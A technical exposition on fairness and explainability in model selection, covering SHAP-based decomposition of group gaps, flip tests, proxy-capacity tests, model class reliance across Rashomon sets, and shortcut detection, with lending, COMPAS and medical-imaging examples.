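*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022), a workshop paper, had already reported the main result. The result concerns models that had not gone through a lender's usual fairness review, and it rests on only a few attempts at removing inputs. The credit bureau also concealed the names of some inputs, which made it harder for the companies to judge which to remove. An expert who knew what every input meant might have done better. Searches published in 2025 by Dai and colleagues and by Langlade and colleagues support the other half of the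 result, because they narrowed gaps by optimising directly, without explanations.

### Why removing the blamed inputs failed

Some of the tools passed the researchers' tests of whether the inputs they named were related to the disparity. But much of the disparity can remain after the developer removes one of those inputs and retrains the model. Suppose the average predicted risk of default differs by eight percentage points between two groups, and SHAP attributes five of those points to payments more than 60 days late. Much of that five-point difference will remain without the input, because people who have been 60 days late have often been 30 or 90 days late as well, and the new model will give those records more weight. Accuracy may also fall if those records are slightly worse predictors.

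In *REFRESH*, Sharma, Lecue and colleagues (2023) observed this effect in data from Home Credit, which lends to people with poor credit histories. They grouped strongly correlated inputs, removed one input from a group, and retrained the model. The new model's AUC was always higher than the SHAP values implied, because another input from the same group could replace the removed one.

A second reason is that the groups in the credit-card data defaulted at different rates, 22% for minority applicants and 13% for the others. Many of the 652 inputs carry some information about default, so a model trained only to predict default will tend to reproduce part of that difference no matter which few are removed. The automated searches could adjust the whole set of inputs, and most of them took the disparity into account during training. Blattner and colleagues think this is probably why the searches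 did better.

The inputs behind a gap also vary between models. When the same tool analysed the boosted trees and the large neural network, the two lists of ten inputs it produced shared an average of only 3.6. An explanation of one model's gap may therefore not apply to another's.

### Using attributions to guide a search

REFRESH uses SHAP values to decide which new models are worth training. The developer first trains a model on all the available inputs and sorts them into correlated groups. For each group G, the program estimates what a model without that group would predict:

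prediction without G ≈ prediction − sum of the SHAP values of the inputs in G

The method uses these estimates to calculate how fair each such model would be, and ranks the groups of inputs. The developer then changes the model in use, removing inputs from the groups that seem to make it less fair and adding unused inputs from the groups that seem to make it fairer. Each change produces a new model, and the developer measures its accuracy and fairness in the usual way. Someone outside the development team can hold the protected data and supply only the fairness scores. The developer can also list inputs that must stay in the model or stay out of it.

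Unlike the removals in the credit-card experiment, this method treats correlated inputs as a group and can add inputs as well as remove them. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 307,511 loan applicants, starting from boosted trees with 184 of the 466 available inputs. They allowed up to 50 additions and 50 removals, in steps of five, which gave 121 models. One of these was slightly fairer and slightly more accurate than the original. The fairest model had an AUC of 0.788, against about 0.796 for the fairest models found under tighter limits on the number of changes. In the published tables, its gap in positive predictions is 2.67 percentage points, against about 27 points for those models. The 2.67 may be the result of a misplaced decimal point, because the text does not describe a tenfold improvement, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

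The method also found fairer alternatives on mortgage data and on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending in Florida. On COMPAS, the fairest model used only the number of prior offences. The experiments compared the new models with the original, but not with models found by an automated search like the one that did well on the credit-card data. No lenders or other decision-makers took part. The evidence therefore supports using REFRESH to train fewer models, particularly when the development team has no access to protected data, but does not show that it finds fairer models than other searches would.

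### Finding out why a gap exists

*Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations* (Chang, Fishman and Neel, 2024) uses attributions to look for problems in the data. It gives an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork. Suppose bright students in a majority group tend to study finance, while those in a minority group tend to study mathematics. A model that looks for bright students by looking for finance students will be accurate overall but miss most of the bright students in the minority, because studying finance is a poor sign of ability in that group.

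Their measure is the difference between an input's average attribution in a subgroup and its average attribution across everyone:

disparity = | average attribution in subgroup − average attribution overall |

The program searches for the subgroup and input with the largest disparity. Subgroups can combine several protected features, such as race, sex and age. There are too many combinations to check one by one, so Chang and colleagues treat the search as an optimisation problem. They ran it on four datasets covering school performance, reoffending, bank marketing and income. In about half the cases, combining protected features revealed a larger disparity than any single feature did.

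On COMPAS, the number of prior offences mattered much more to predictions for a subgroup made up largely of Native American and African American men, about 9% of the training data. The model was slightly less accurate for them and had a slightly higher false positive rate. Chang and colleagues first trained a separate model for the subgroup, which raised its accuracy by 7% and cut its false positive rate by 7.5%. They also tried removing prior offences from the model. This narrowed the disparity moderately, but it noticeably reduced performance, much as removing inputs did in the credit-card experiment. The separate model worked better technically, but the organisation would have to use race and sex to choose which model to apply, which US lenders could not safely do. A third response is to ask whether police treat these men differently, in which case their recorded prior offences may partly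 reflect policing.

A large disparity in importance does not establish that a model is unfair. In one COMPAS subgroup with a large disparity, the false positive rate was 40 percentage points higher than in the whole dataset, but in another it was 12 points lower. The method examines one model at a time, and Chang and colleagues did not test it with analysts or use it to choose between models. A developer could apply it to two candidates with similar gaps, then ask someone who knows the data whether either depends on an input that means different things for different groups.

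### Sorting candidates by what they rely on

In *Visual Model Selection using Feature Importance Clusters in Fairness-Performance Similarity Optimized Space*, Kitharidis, Veenman and colleagues (2025) use attributions to organise many candidate models. They trained 200 decision trees on the Adult income data, varying how strongly the training favoured fairness over accuracy. For each tree they recorded the AUC, a parity score and the average SHAP importance of each input. The parity score is 1 when predictions do not differ by race, gender or age, and reflects whichever group does worst.

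The program then learns a distance measure for the trees' importance scores that places trees with similar accuracy and fairness close together. A standard clustering method uses this distance to divide the trees into groups, and several statistical checks, taken together, favoured using five groups.

| Trees in cluster | Average AUC | Average parity score | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0.549 | 0.96 | Almost none |
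| 36 | 0.765 | 0.80 | Education, capital gains |
| 36 | 0.889 | 0.46 | Marital status, family relationship |
| 15 | 0.894 | 0.34 | Marital status, family relationship |
| 54 | 0.896 | 0.20 | As above, with capital gains, gender and age |

The last three clusters differ by at most 0.7 points of AUC, but their parity scores range from 0.20 to 0.46. An organisation that picked the most accurate tree would accept much larger group differences for very little extra accuracy. It could learn this from the AUC and parity scores alone. The attributions also show that the most accurate trees used gender and age, which would be a reason not to use those trees in lending, whatever their outcomes. Importance scores varied most within the cluster of 15, so trees with nearly the same accuracy and fairness can rely on different inputs.

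The close match between clusters and outcomes is weak evidence that importance scores predict fairness, because the program used the outcomes to define the distance. The researchers tested the method on the Adult data and a set of bank-marketing data. They say studies with auditors, policymakers and other users are still to be done.

### A rule for adding explanations

An organisation can choose between models on group outcomes alone if it has reliable group records, a large enough test sample from the population it will serve, and no candidate model that might break a rule about inputs. The models' accuracy should differ by no more than the tolerance it set in advance. It should also choose a fairness measure before comparing the models, because the adverse impact ratio and the standardised gap can favour different models.

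An organisation should add explanations to its comparison of group outcomes when a rule restricts what the model may rely on, when someone has to account for a gap between groups, or when the leading models have similar outcomes and the choice between them depends on their inputs. If the population is about to change, explanations can suggest which inputs to investigate while the organisation collects a new sample. If group records are missing or poor, it should try to improve them first, because explanations of a gap would reflect the same errors. Developers can also use attributions to decide which models to train next, but they should measure each new model's group outcomes before calling it fairer.

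## Measuring reliance on protected features and proxies

A lender that is prohibited from using race must know whether any of its candidate models uses it, either directly or through other inputs. Approval rates cannot show this, so the lender needs to measure what each model relies on. Several measures exist, and they can rank the same models differently. Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, are a good starting point because they connect reliance on individual inputs to the gap between groups.

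### Shapley values and the group gap

Lloyd Shapley published a rule for sharing a payoff among players in 1953. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted the rule to explain predictions and named the result SHAP. The players are the model's d inputs, and the payoff is the prediction f(x) for one person x. SHAP needs a value function v(S), which is the expected prediction when we know only the inputs in a set S.

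Suppose we reveal the person's inputs one at a time, in random order. Each new input changes the expected prediction and receives credit for that change. The Shapley value of input i is its average credit over all possible orders:

φᵢ(x) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, the first one's value is half of v({1}) − v(∅) plus half of v({1, 2}) − v({2}). The number of sets doubles with each extra input, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of sets. For decision trees, there is a faster exact method.

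In any order, the credits add up to the difference between the actual prediction and v(∅), the expected prediction before we know anything about the person. Their averages must therefore add up to it as well:

φ₁(x) + φ₂(x) + … + φ_d(x) = f(x) − v(∅)

*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) calls this property additivity. Other researchers call it local accuracy, efficiency or completeness, and some use "additivity" for a separate rule about combining two games.

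Additivity makes it possible to divide a group gap among the inputs. If we average both sides over everyone in group A, the mean score in A equals v(∅) plus the sum of the mean attributions in A. The same is true of group B. When we subtract one from the other, v(∅) cancels:

mean score in A − mean score in B = Σ ( mean φᵢ in A − mean φᵢ in B )

The gap in mean score therefore equals the sum of each input's gap in mean attribution. This holds for any model and any choice of v, as long as v(∅) is the same for both groups. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) uses the same property to split a disparity between groups into a contribution from each feature. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) instead builds the group difference into the value function, so that the Shapley values add up to the disparity directly.

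*Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, part of the SHAP software documentation, demonstrates the method on 10,000 simulated loan applicants. Men and women in the simulation have the same true risk of default, but women's reported incomes are too low by a random amount of up to 30,000. A boosted-tree model trained on these data rates women as riskier, and dividing the gap among the model's inputs correctly traces it to reported income. The result would look much the same if women really earned less, so the lender needs other evidence to decide whether to correct the income records.

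Contributions from different features can also cancel out. In another simulation, errors in women's job histories raised their predicted risk, while missing records of women's defaults lowered it. Men and women had about equal mean scores, but the attributions showed two opposing gaps between them. A woman affected by only one of the errors could still receive the wrong score.

The equation applies to mean scores, and approval rates can differ between groups even when mean scores do not. Suppose a model adds two inputs that are each +1 or −1, and approves anyone who scores at least 1. In group A the two inputs always match, so half the applicants score 2 and half score −2. In group B they always differ, so everyone scores 0. Each input is +1 for half of each group, so neither the mean score nor any mean attribution differs between the groups. Yet the model approves half of group A and nobody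 in group B. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proves more generally that attributions can each be independent of group membership when the predictions are not, and vice versa. To divide a gap in approval rates among the inputs, an analyst can explain the yes-or-no decision, coded as 1 or 0, instead of the score.

### What it means to leave an input out

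Shapley's formula does not say what a model would predict when some inputs are unknown. The interventional version fills in the unknown inputs with values from other people, chosen without regard to what we know about this person:

v(S) = average of f(x_S, X′_rest) over people X′

The conditional version averages over people who match this person on the known inputs:

v(S) = average of f(X) over people with X_S = x_S

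The two versions agree only when the inputs are independent of one another, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods.

The difference matters for protected features. Changing an input that the model never receives cannot change its prediction, so the interventional version always gives it a value of zero. The conditional version can give it a nonzero value, because knowing a person's group changes what we expect their other inputs to be. If most people in group A have low debts, learning that an applicant belongs to A raises the expected prediction of a model that uses only debt.

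Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, using health-survey records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The interventional version gave body mass index no credit, while the conditional version gave it a substantial amount, mostly by reducing the credit given to the real inputs. Chen and colleagues suggest using the conditional version to detect a model's hidden dependence on a sensitive feature, though they note that a simple correlation analysis can also find proxies for that feature.

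"True to the Model or True to the Data?" favors the interventional version for explaining what a particular model does. In a test on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, the researchers ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value and replaced the top-ranked ones with their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking, because the conditional ranking gave credit to inputs that barely affected the model. The paper's advice suggests running both versions when checking for discrimination. The interventional version shows whether a model uses the protected column, and the conditional version shows how closely its predictions follow group membership.

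Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) are more sceptical in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. The interventional version of Shapley values runs the model on combinations of inputs that may never occur, so the results partly reflect how the model behaves on those combinations. The conditional version requires estimates of how all the inputs relate to one another, and its results depend on which features the analyst decides to count. If one feature is an exact copy of another, counting both changes the attributions even though the model and the data are the same, so two fairness audits of one model could report different numbers.

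An analyst also needs to know which version the software calculates. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional version, but their general-purpose method, KernelSHAP, assumes that inputs are independent, so its results are closer to the interventional version. TreeSHAP, the method for decision trees, has a setting that estimates conditional values. Kumar and colleagues point out that even this setting cannot credit a feature the model never receives, because the trees contain no information about it. If TreeSHAP gives race a value of zero, that isn't evidence that the model is free of proxies for race.

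### Three equally accurate models

An invented example shows how these measures can disagree. A lender has 50 applicants from group A, 30 of whom would repay, and 50 from group B, 25 of whom would repay. Model 1 approves everyone with low debt. Model 2 approves everyone from certain neighbourhoods. Model 3 approves everyone with low debt, plus group B applicants who have lived at the same address for a long time.

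| Model | Approved in A (repay + default) | Approved in B (repay + default) | Errors | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: debt | 24 + 4 = 28 | 20 + 5 = 25 | 20 | 0.89 |
| 2: neighbourhood | 29 + 9 = 38 | 16 + 1 = 17 | 20 | 0.45 |
| 3: debt, plus tenancy for B | 24 + 4 = 28 | 21 + 6 = 27 | 20 | 0.96 |

An error means refusing someone who would repay or approving someone who would default. Each model makes ten errors in each group, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one. Model 3 has the most equal approval rates, but Model 1 does better on equal opportunity because it approves 80% of those who would repay in each group, while Model 3 approves 80% in A and 84% in B.

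Many SHAP charts rank inputs by mean absolute attribution, which is the average size of an input's contribution, ignoring its sign. Model 1 has one input and approves 53 of the 100 applicants, so v(∅) is 0.53. Low debt contributes 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 for each approved applicant, and high debt contributes −0.53 for each of the others. The mean absolute attribution is

(0.53 × 0.47) + (0.47 × 0.53) = 0.498

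Model 2 approves 55 applicants, so the figure for neighbourhood is 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495. By this measure, debt in Model 1 and neighbourhood in Model 2 are almost equally important. The measure does not show that one model treats group B far worse than the other.

The models differ in the gap in mean attribution between groups. In Model 1, the mean attribution for debt is 0.56 − 0.53 = 0.03 in group A and 0.50 − 0.53 = −0.03 in group B, a gap of 0.06. In Model 2, the means for neighbourhood are 0.21 and −0.21, a gap of 0.42. With a single input, additivity makes these gaps equal to the differences in approval rate, so here the attributions add no information to the table of outcomes. They become useful when a model has many inputs and the lender wants to know which ones account for the difference in approval rate.

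Model 3 uses debt, tenancy and group, so its attributions depend on which applicants have a long tenancy. Suppose only four do, and all four have high debts. Model 3 approves the two in group B because of their long tenancy but refuses the two in group A. The interventional version then divides the two-percentage-point gap in approval rates into 0.056 from debt, −0.033 from group membership and −0.003 from tenancy. Debt favours group A, and the use of group membership offsets more than half of that advantage.

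In Model 3, the mean absolute attribution for group membership is only 0.016, against 0.488 for debt. A reviewer looking at a chart of average importance could easily dismiss group membership, although it decides the outcome for the people it affects. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) proposes checking for equal approval rates by testing whether the protected feature's mean absolute SHAP value is close to zero. That check fails in this example. Model 2 has the largest gap in approval rates, but its value is exactly zero because group membership is not one of its inputs. Only Model 3 has a value above zero, and it has the smallest gap.

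The conditional version does better with Model 2. If the analyst counts group membership as a feature alongside neighbourhood, its attribution is half of 0.76 − 0.55, or 0.105, for every applicant in group A, and −0.105 for every applicant in group B. For Model 1 the figure is 0.015, so the conditional version correctly identifies Model 2 as the one whose decisions follow group membership most closely. But if the analyst also counts a postcode that exactly duplicates the neighbourhood, the attribution to group membership falls to a third of the difference, or 0.07. Kumar and colleagues warn that the number means little unless the analyst counts the same features for every candidate model.

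### The flip test

A flip test shows more directly whether a model uses the protected column. The analyst changes each applicant's recorded group, leaves everything else the same, and counts how many decisions change. Models 1 and 2 do not receive the column, so none of their decisions change. Four of Model 3's decisions change. It would approve the two refused group A applicants with long tenancies if they were recorded as members of B, and it would refuse the two group B applicants approved for their tenancies if they were recorded as members of A.

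The model with the most equal approval rates, Model 3, is therefore the only one that directly uses group membership. A lender that chose on the adverse impact ratio alone would pick it, but one that is not allowed to use the protected column would have to reject it. How the law treats each model is a separate matter. Model 1 does not directly use group membership, and it has a much smaller gap than Model 2 with the same number of errors.

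Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, survey research on models that meet the usual standards for outcomes but apply different reasoning to different groups. They argue that explanations produced after training can never certify that a model doesn't do this, because certification requires assumptions about cause and effect that the data alone cannot support. Their argument is convincing for proxies but matters less for direct use of a protected column, since anyone who can run the model can prove that it uses the column by changing the column's value and finding one decision that changes.

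Finding no changes is weaker evidence than finding some. Model 3 would pass the test if none of the test applicants with high debts had a long tenancy. The analyst should therefore use a large sample and record changes in scores as well as decisions, because a change in score too small to move anyone in the sample across the cut-off could still move later applicants across it. The analyst should also record the direction of each change. All four changes in the example show an advantage for group B, but a model that helped some members of each group could produce the same total.

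Flipping a protected feature can produce cases that make little sense. The Adult income data, for example, include a "relationship" column with values such as "husband" and "wife". If the analyst changes a husband's recorded sex to female but leaves the relationship column alone, the model has probably never seen that combination, and its prediction may be unreliable. The analyst can exclude such cases or change both columns, but changing both columns measures the model's combined reliance on sex and relationship.

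Popoola and Sheppard describe a stricter standard than the flip test, counterfactual fairness, which requires a prediction to stay the same when a person's protected feature changes along with everything that would have been different as a result. Applying this standard to Model 2 requires estimating where each group A applicant would have lived as a member of group B. If many would have lived in other neighbourhoods, Model 2 would fail, although it passes the flip test. The estimates depend on a causal model of how people come to live where they do, and analysts may reasonably disagree about that model.

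### Why deleting the protected column is not enough

Deleting the protected column guarantees a perfect result on the flip test but may have little other effect. Model 2 never receives group membership, yet it approves 76% of group A and 34% of group B. An algorithm trained to predict an outcome will use any input that improves its predictions, including one that helps mainly by indicating a person's group.

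Another of SHAP's simulations isolates this effect. The training data omitted some of women's defaults, so women looked safer than they were. When the model had only four ordinary inputs, none closely related to sex, it gave men and women about the same average score. Adding a shopping score for an invented brand, which was correlated with sex but unrelated to ability to repay, made the model rate women as safer. SHAP attributed the whole difference to the shopping score.

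The next simulation added sex as an input. The disparity moved from the shopping score to sex, while a separate disparity caused by errors in women's job histories stayed with job history. The reverse happens when a developer deletes the protected column and retrains. The model can recover the lost information from a proxy, and the effect of the faulty records remains.

The simulation also suggests that the protected column can help diagnose the source of a disparity. A developer can train one model with the column and one without it, for comparison, and see which disparities move to the column. Those that move probably come from the recorded outcomes, and those that don't probably come from errors in an input. The simulation separated the two cleanly because it had one obvious proxy and known errors. With hundreds of correlated inputs, only part of a disparity may move, so the comparison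 gives only a hint. If the law forbids using the column, the developer should not deploy the model that has it.

An organisation that removes a protected feature from a model's inputs should still keep it in separate records, because testers need it to check for gaps between groups and for proxies.

### Testing inputs as proxies

Lenders often look for proxies by measuring how strongly each input correlates with a protected feature. Because correlation averages over all applicants, it can miss an input that reveals group membership for only a few of them. For example, a yes-or-no input might be "yes" for only 1% of applicants, almost all of them from one group. Its correlation with group membership would be low, but a complex model could still use it to treat those applicants differently.

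Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test for this problem. (This is a different Sharma from the lead author of REFRESH.) The test measures an input's proxy capacity, meaning how far the input can reveal someone's group. The analyst divides the input's values into regions, such as ten bands with equal numbers of people, and finds the region where the group makes up the largest share. The input counts as a proxy if that share reaches a threshold

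T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of everyone in the data and B is the strength of evidence required. B compares how common the region is among members of the group with how common it is among everyone else. At B = 3, people in the group must be three times as likely as others to fall in the region.

This formula applies the same standard to large and small groups, whereas a fixed cut-off is stricter for small ones. Requiring a 95% share corresponds to B = 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but to about 614 for a group that makes up 3%, so it would miss many strong proxies for small minorities.

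Sharma compared the test with five standard measures of association on 10,000 synthetic records, in which the protected group made up 20%. The strongest version of one input had a narrow range of values where 91% of people belonged to the group. Its correlation with group membership was only 0.02, and its AUC for predicting membership was 0.52, barely better than guessing. For a rare yes-or-no input, the group's highest share was 92% and the correlation was 0.19. Some of the other measures responded to the narrow range, but none gave similar readings for equally revealing inputs of different kinds.

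On the Adult data, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for being male, "wife" as a proxy for being female, and particular countries of birth as proxies for race. Mutual information, a common measure of association, ranked birth in the United States above birth in China, India or Vietnam as an indicator of Asian or Pacific Islander identity, so a reviewer who relied on it could have flagged the wrong value.

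A lender must still decide what to do about a flagged input. In Californian census data, people in the category "some other race" made up about 12% of the sample but 29% of those without a high-school diploma, just above the threshold of 28% at B = 3. Removing education from a model that predicts income lowered its AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. Sharma instead trained a second model to adjust each person's education value, using their other inputs, so that it revealed less about race. One version lowered the highest share to 16% and avoided about three-quarters of the accuracy loss from removing education. The deployed model doesn't use race as an input, but the developer needs race data to train the adjustment, and Sharma acknowledges that the method's legality is unsettled.

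Upstart, a US lending company, employs Sharma, funded the work, and has applied for patents on some of the methods. This commercial interest is a weak reason to doubt the results on synthetic data, which follow directly from the definitions, but a better reason to want independent tests of the adjustment on real loans. Lenders also have to choose B themselves, so a company could pick a value that clears the inputs it wants to keep.

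Estimated group labels complicate the test. If a lender's estimates average 0.9 for true members of a group and 0.1 for everyone else, a region that is really 95% group members will appear to be 86%. Sharma lowers the threshold to compensate. This correction fails when the lender also used the input being tested to make the estimates, for example by estimating race partly from addresses and then testing postcodes.

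The invented example shows that the test can pass an input that leads to a large gap in approvals. The neighbourhoods that Model 2 refuses contain 33 applicants from group B and 12 from group A, so group B's share is 73%. With groups of equal size, the threshold at B = 3 is 75%, so neighbourhood passes even though Model 2 approves fewer than half as many B applicants as A applicants. Because proxy capacity is a property of the input alone, it doesn't measure how much a model relies on that input. A model that relies entirely on a moderately revealing input can produce a larger gap than one that barely uses a strong proxy. As Sharma points out, the test can also miss inputs that act as a proxy only in combination.

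Another definition, which Sharma attributes to the Federal Reserve, counts an input as a proxy only if it predicts the outcome purely because of its association with the group. An analyst can test this by checking whether the input still predicts the outcome within each group. In group A, 29 of the 38 applicants from approved neighbourhoods would repay, compared with one of the 12 from other neighbourhoods. In group B, the figures are 16 of 17 and nine of 33. Neighbourhood predicts repayment within both groups, so it is not a proxy under this definition. A lender could defend the input on that basis, but it would still have to explain why it chose Model 2 when Model 1 was equally accurate and had a much smaller gap.

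An analyst can also test for the proxies that a model actually uses. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) does this with an "Equal Treatment Inspector", a second model that predicts people's group from the main model's attributions. Inputs that the main model ignores have attributions of zero, so they cannot help the prediction, but combinations of inputs can. In the example, the inspector's AUC is 0.53 for Model 1 and 0.71 for Model 2. It is 1 for Model 3, because group membership has a negative attribution for every applicant in A and a positive one for every applicant in B. The inspector detects even slight direct use of a protected column, but its AUC does not measure how much that use affects decisions, so the analyst still needs the flip test and the group gaps. All of these figures also depend on correct attributions, and the way a dataset codes its inputs can distort SHAP values.

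### How little an accurate model can rely on a feature

The measures so far apply to models that the developer has already trained. A lender may also want to know whether some other model, equally accurate, would rely less on a protected feature or a proxy. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, address this with model class reliance. They first define a single model's reliance on a feature as

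MR(f) = loss after scrambling the feature / original loss

Model reliance (MR) is the permutation importance that Rudin and colleagues calculated for the FICO models. An MR of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature. Model class reliance is the range of MR across the Rashomon set, from the least that an equally accurate model can rely on the feature to the most.

If the lower end of the range is 1, at least one equally accurate model does not rely on the feature, and an organisation that uses the feature anyway cannot justify doing so by accuracy. If the lower end is well above 1, every model in the set relies on the feature, so the organisation must accept that reliance, widen the tolerance or use a different class of model. If the upper end is close to 1, the choice of model hardly affects reliance on the feature.

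Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. The company keeps the formula secret, so the researchers built models to imitate its violent-offence score for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They counted a model as accurate enough if its loss was within about 10% of a reference model's. They scrambled race and sex together, and then age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony.

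| Features scrambled | Reference model | Range across near-best models | 95% interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Some near-best models did not use race or sex, and scrambling those two features raised no near-best model's loss by more than 56%. Every near-best model needed the other three features. Race and sex would have seemed almost irrelevant from the reference model alone, even though an equally good imitation could depend on them much more.

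These results concern models that imitate the COMPAS score, not models that predict reoffending. They apply to COMPAS itself only if the class contains a near-best model that relies on these features as much as COMPAS does, which Fisher and colleagues explicitly assume. The other features could still be proxies for race, since records of prior offences may partly reflect policing.

A developer can include suspected proxies in the analysis by scrambling them together with the protected feature. If the lower end of the range for race, postcode and surname together is 1, some accurate model doesn't rely on any of them. This is a more demanding test than examining each feature separately. In the invented example, the lower end is 1 for debt and for neighbourhood, because Model 2 doesn't use debt and Model 1 doesn't use neighbourhood, but all three models use at least one of them. *Variable Importance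 Clouds* (2019) records each model's reliance on every feature at once, so a developer can see whether reducing reliance on one feature increases reliance on another.

When features overlap, ordinary model reliance does not distinguish information unique to one feature from information it shares with others. Fisher and colleagues therefore define a conditional version, which scrambles a feature only among people who match on all the others. This measures how much the model depends on what that feature alone contributes, and it avoids impossible combinations of feature values. But when there are many features, few people match exactly, and the analyst has to make further assumptions to estimate conditional reliance.

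The main practical difficulty is finding the ends of the range. For linear models and some more flexible classes, Fisher and colleagues can calculate limits that the true range cannot exceed, but they leave neural networks as an open problem. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) lists every near-best tree and computes the exact range from them. On data about reoffending, features based on prior offences were very important to some trees. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) found that, on the same kind of data, estimates from a sample of near-best rule sets were consistently close to the range found by listing them all.

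One accurate model that does not rely on a feature is enough to show that such models exist. The range of reliance in a sample always lies inside the true range, so such a model may exist even if a sample of 400 contains none. A lender should therefore not use a sample to claim that a proxy is indispensable. The sampled model that relies least on the feature may rely more on another proxy or have a larger group gap, and the developer should check both before preferring it.

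## Looking for models that will fail outside the test data

A model that uses no protected features or proxies can still fail on cases unlike those in its test data. Researchers call a pattern a shortcut if it predicts the outcome in the test data but has no stable link to the outcome, like the ID numbers that predicted patients' diagnoses.

### Why equal accuracy gives little warning

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can return many models that are equally accurate on held-back data but behave differently elsewhere. One of its examples is an epidemic, in which infections initially grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A forecaster can estimate only this growth rate from early case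 counts. The rate is 0.2 per day if β = 0.3 and D = 10, but also if β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both pairs of values fit the early data equally well. Yet the first pair implies that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 4.5%. To choose between them, the forecaster needs outside information, such as how long patients stay infectious.

The same thing happens with much larger models. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which classifiers would do best on pixelated ones. The researchers also built 1,000 genetic scores for predicting eye pressure, using data from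 mostly British people. The scores' ranking on British test data had a correlation of only 0.135 with their ranking on other people.

Results on one kind of changed data also did little to predict results on another, so a developer should test the model on the kinds of changes it is likely to encounter.

A model may rely on a shortcut because the shortcut contains information that the legitimate inputs lack. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions that they think are cancerous, and a classifier can learn to look for the ink. A classifier that ignores the ink will do worse on the test images and may fall outside the Rashomon set. In other datasets, the legitimate inputs are sufficient, and whether a model uses the shortcut depends on chance. D'Amour and colleagues are mainly concerned with this second situation, where a developer can avoid the shortcut without losing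 accuracy.

More recent work connects underspecification to the Rashomon set. Zuin and Veloso (2025), in *A 6 or a 9?*, treat underspecification as a problem for machine learning in general, not just for neural networks. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* points out that models with the same pooled performance can differ at individual sites. Suppose three hospitals supply equal numbers of test cases. One model is 80% accurate at each hospital, and another is 88%, 86% and 66% accurate. Both average 80%, but the third hospital should not use the second model. The paper therefore offers a stricter definition of the Rashomon set, which requires the models to be similar enough at each of a chosen share of sites.

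### A procedure for finding shortcuts

The developer should first list inputs that should not matter, with help from someone who knows how the data were produced. D'Amour and colleagues did this for models that predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 US patients. Doctors order extra blood tests, at unusual hours, for patients who need close monitoring. The timing and choice of tests therefore help predict kidney injury, but they also depend on staffing and ward routines, which vary between hospitals.

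Next, the developer calculates each candidate's attributions for the listed inputs. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) advise using cases that contain the suspected shortcut and explaining the prediction that the shortcut would favour. For example, if a hospital's tag appears mainly on images of sick patients, the developer should explain the "sick" prediction for images with the tag.

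The developer then changes the suspected shortcut and records how the predictions change. For the kidney models, the researchers shifted each patient's record to a different time of day, then also removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. They did this for 15 neural networks with similar test scores. Performance fell and became more varied. In two networks that differed only in their random seed, most of the decisions that changed in one did not change in the other. This is strong evidence that the networks relied on hospital routine to different degrees, but it doesn't show that all of this reliance was wrong, because kidney function itself varies over the day.

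Retraining without the input shows whether the model's accuracy depends on it. In a preliminary test, a kidney model without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test data, so a developer could prefer it without losing accuracy. If accuracy had fallen, the developer would have to ask whether the shortcut had inflated accuracy on the test data. If it had, the tolerance should apply to performance on data without the shortcut, because otherwise it would exclude the models the developer is looking for.

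Finally, the developer tests the remaining candidates on data from another source, such as a different hospital, lender or year. This can reveal failures that nobody thought to list. If the developer uses these results to choose a model, they need data from yet another source to estimate how well it will perform.

### Chest X-rays and hospital markings

In 2020, several research groups published neural networks that appeared to detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained similar networks to find out what such networks had learned. Their first dataset contained 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from a single US hospital. A network could therefore separate the positive images from the negative ones using any consistent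 difference between the two sources. Their second dataset contained 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images, all from hospitals in the same region of Spain.

Networks trained on the first dataset did well on held-back images from it, but lost half their predictive performance on the second. (If a perfect model lost half its advantage over guessing, its AUC would fall from 1 to 0.75.) Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on their own test images but poorly on the first dataset, even though the Spanish images came from more similar sources. Simpler models had the same problem.

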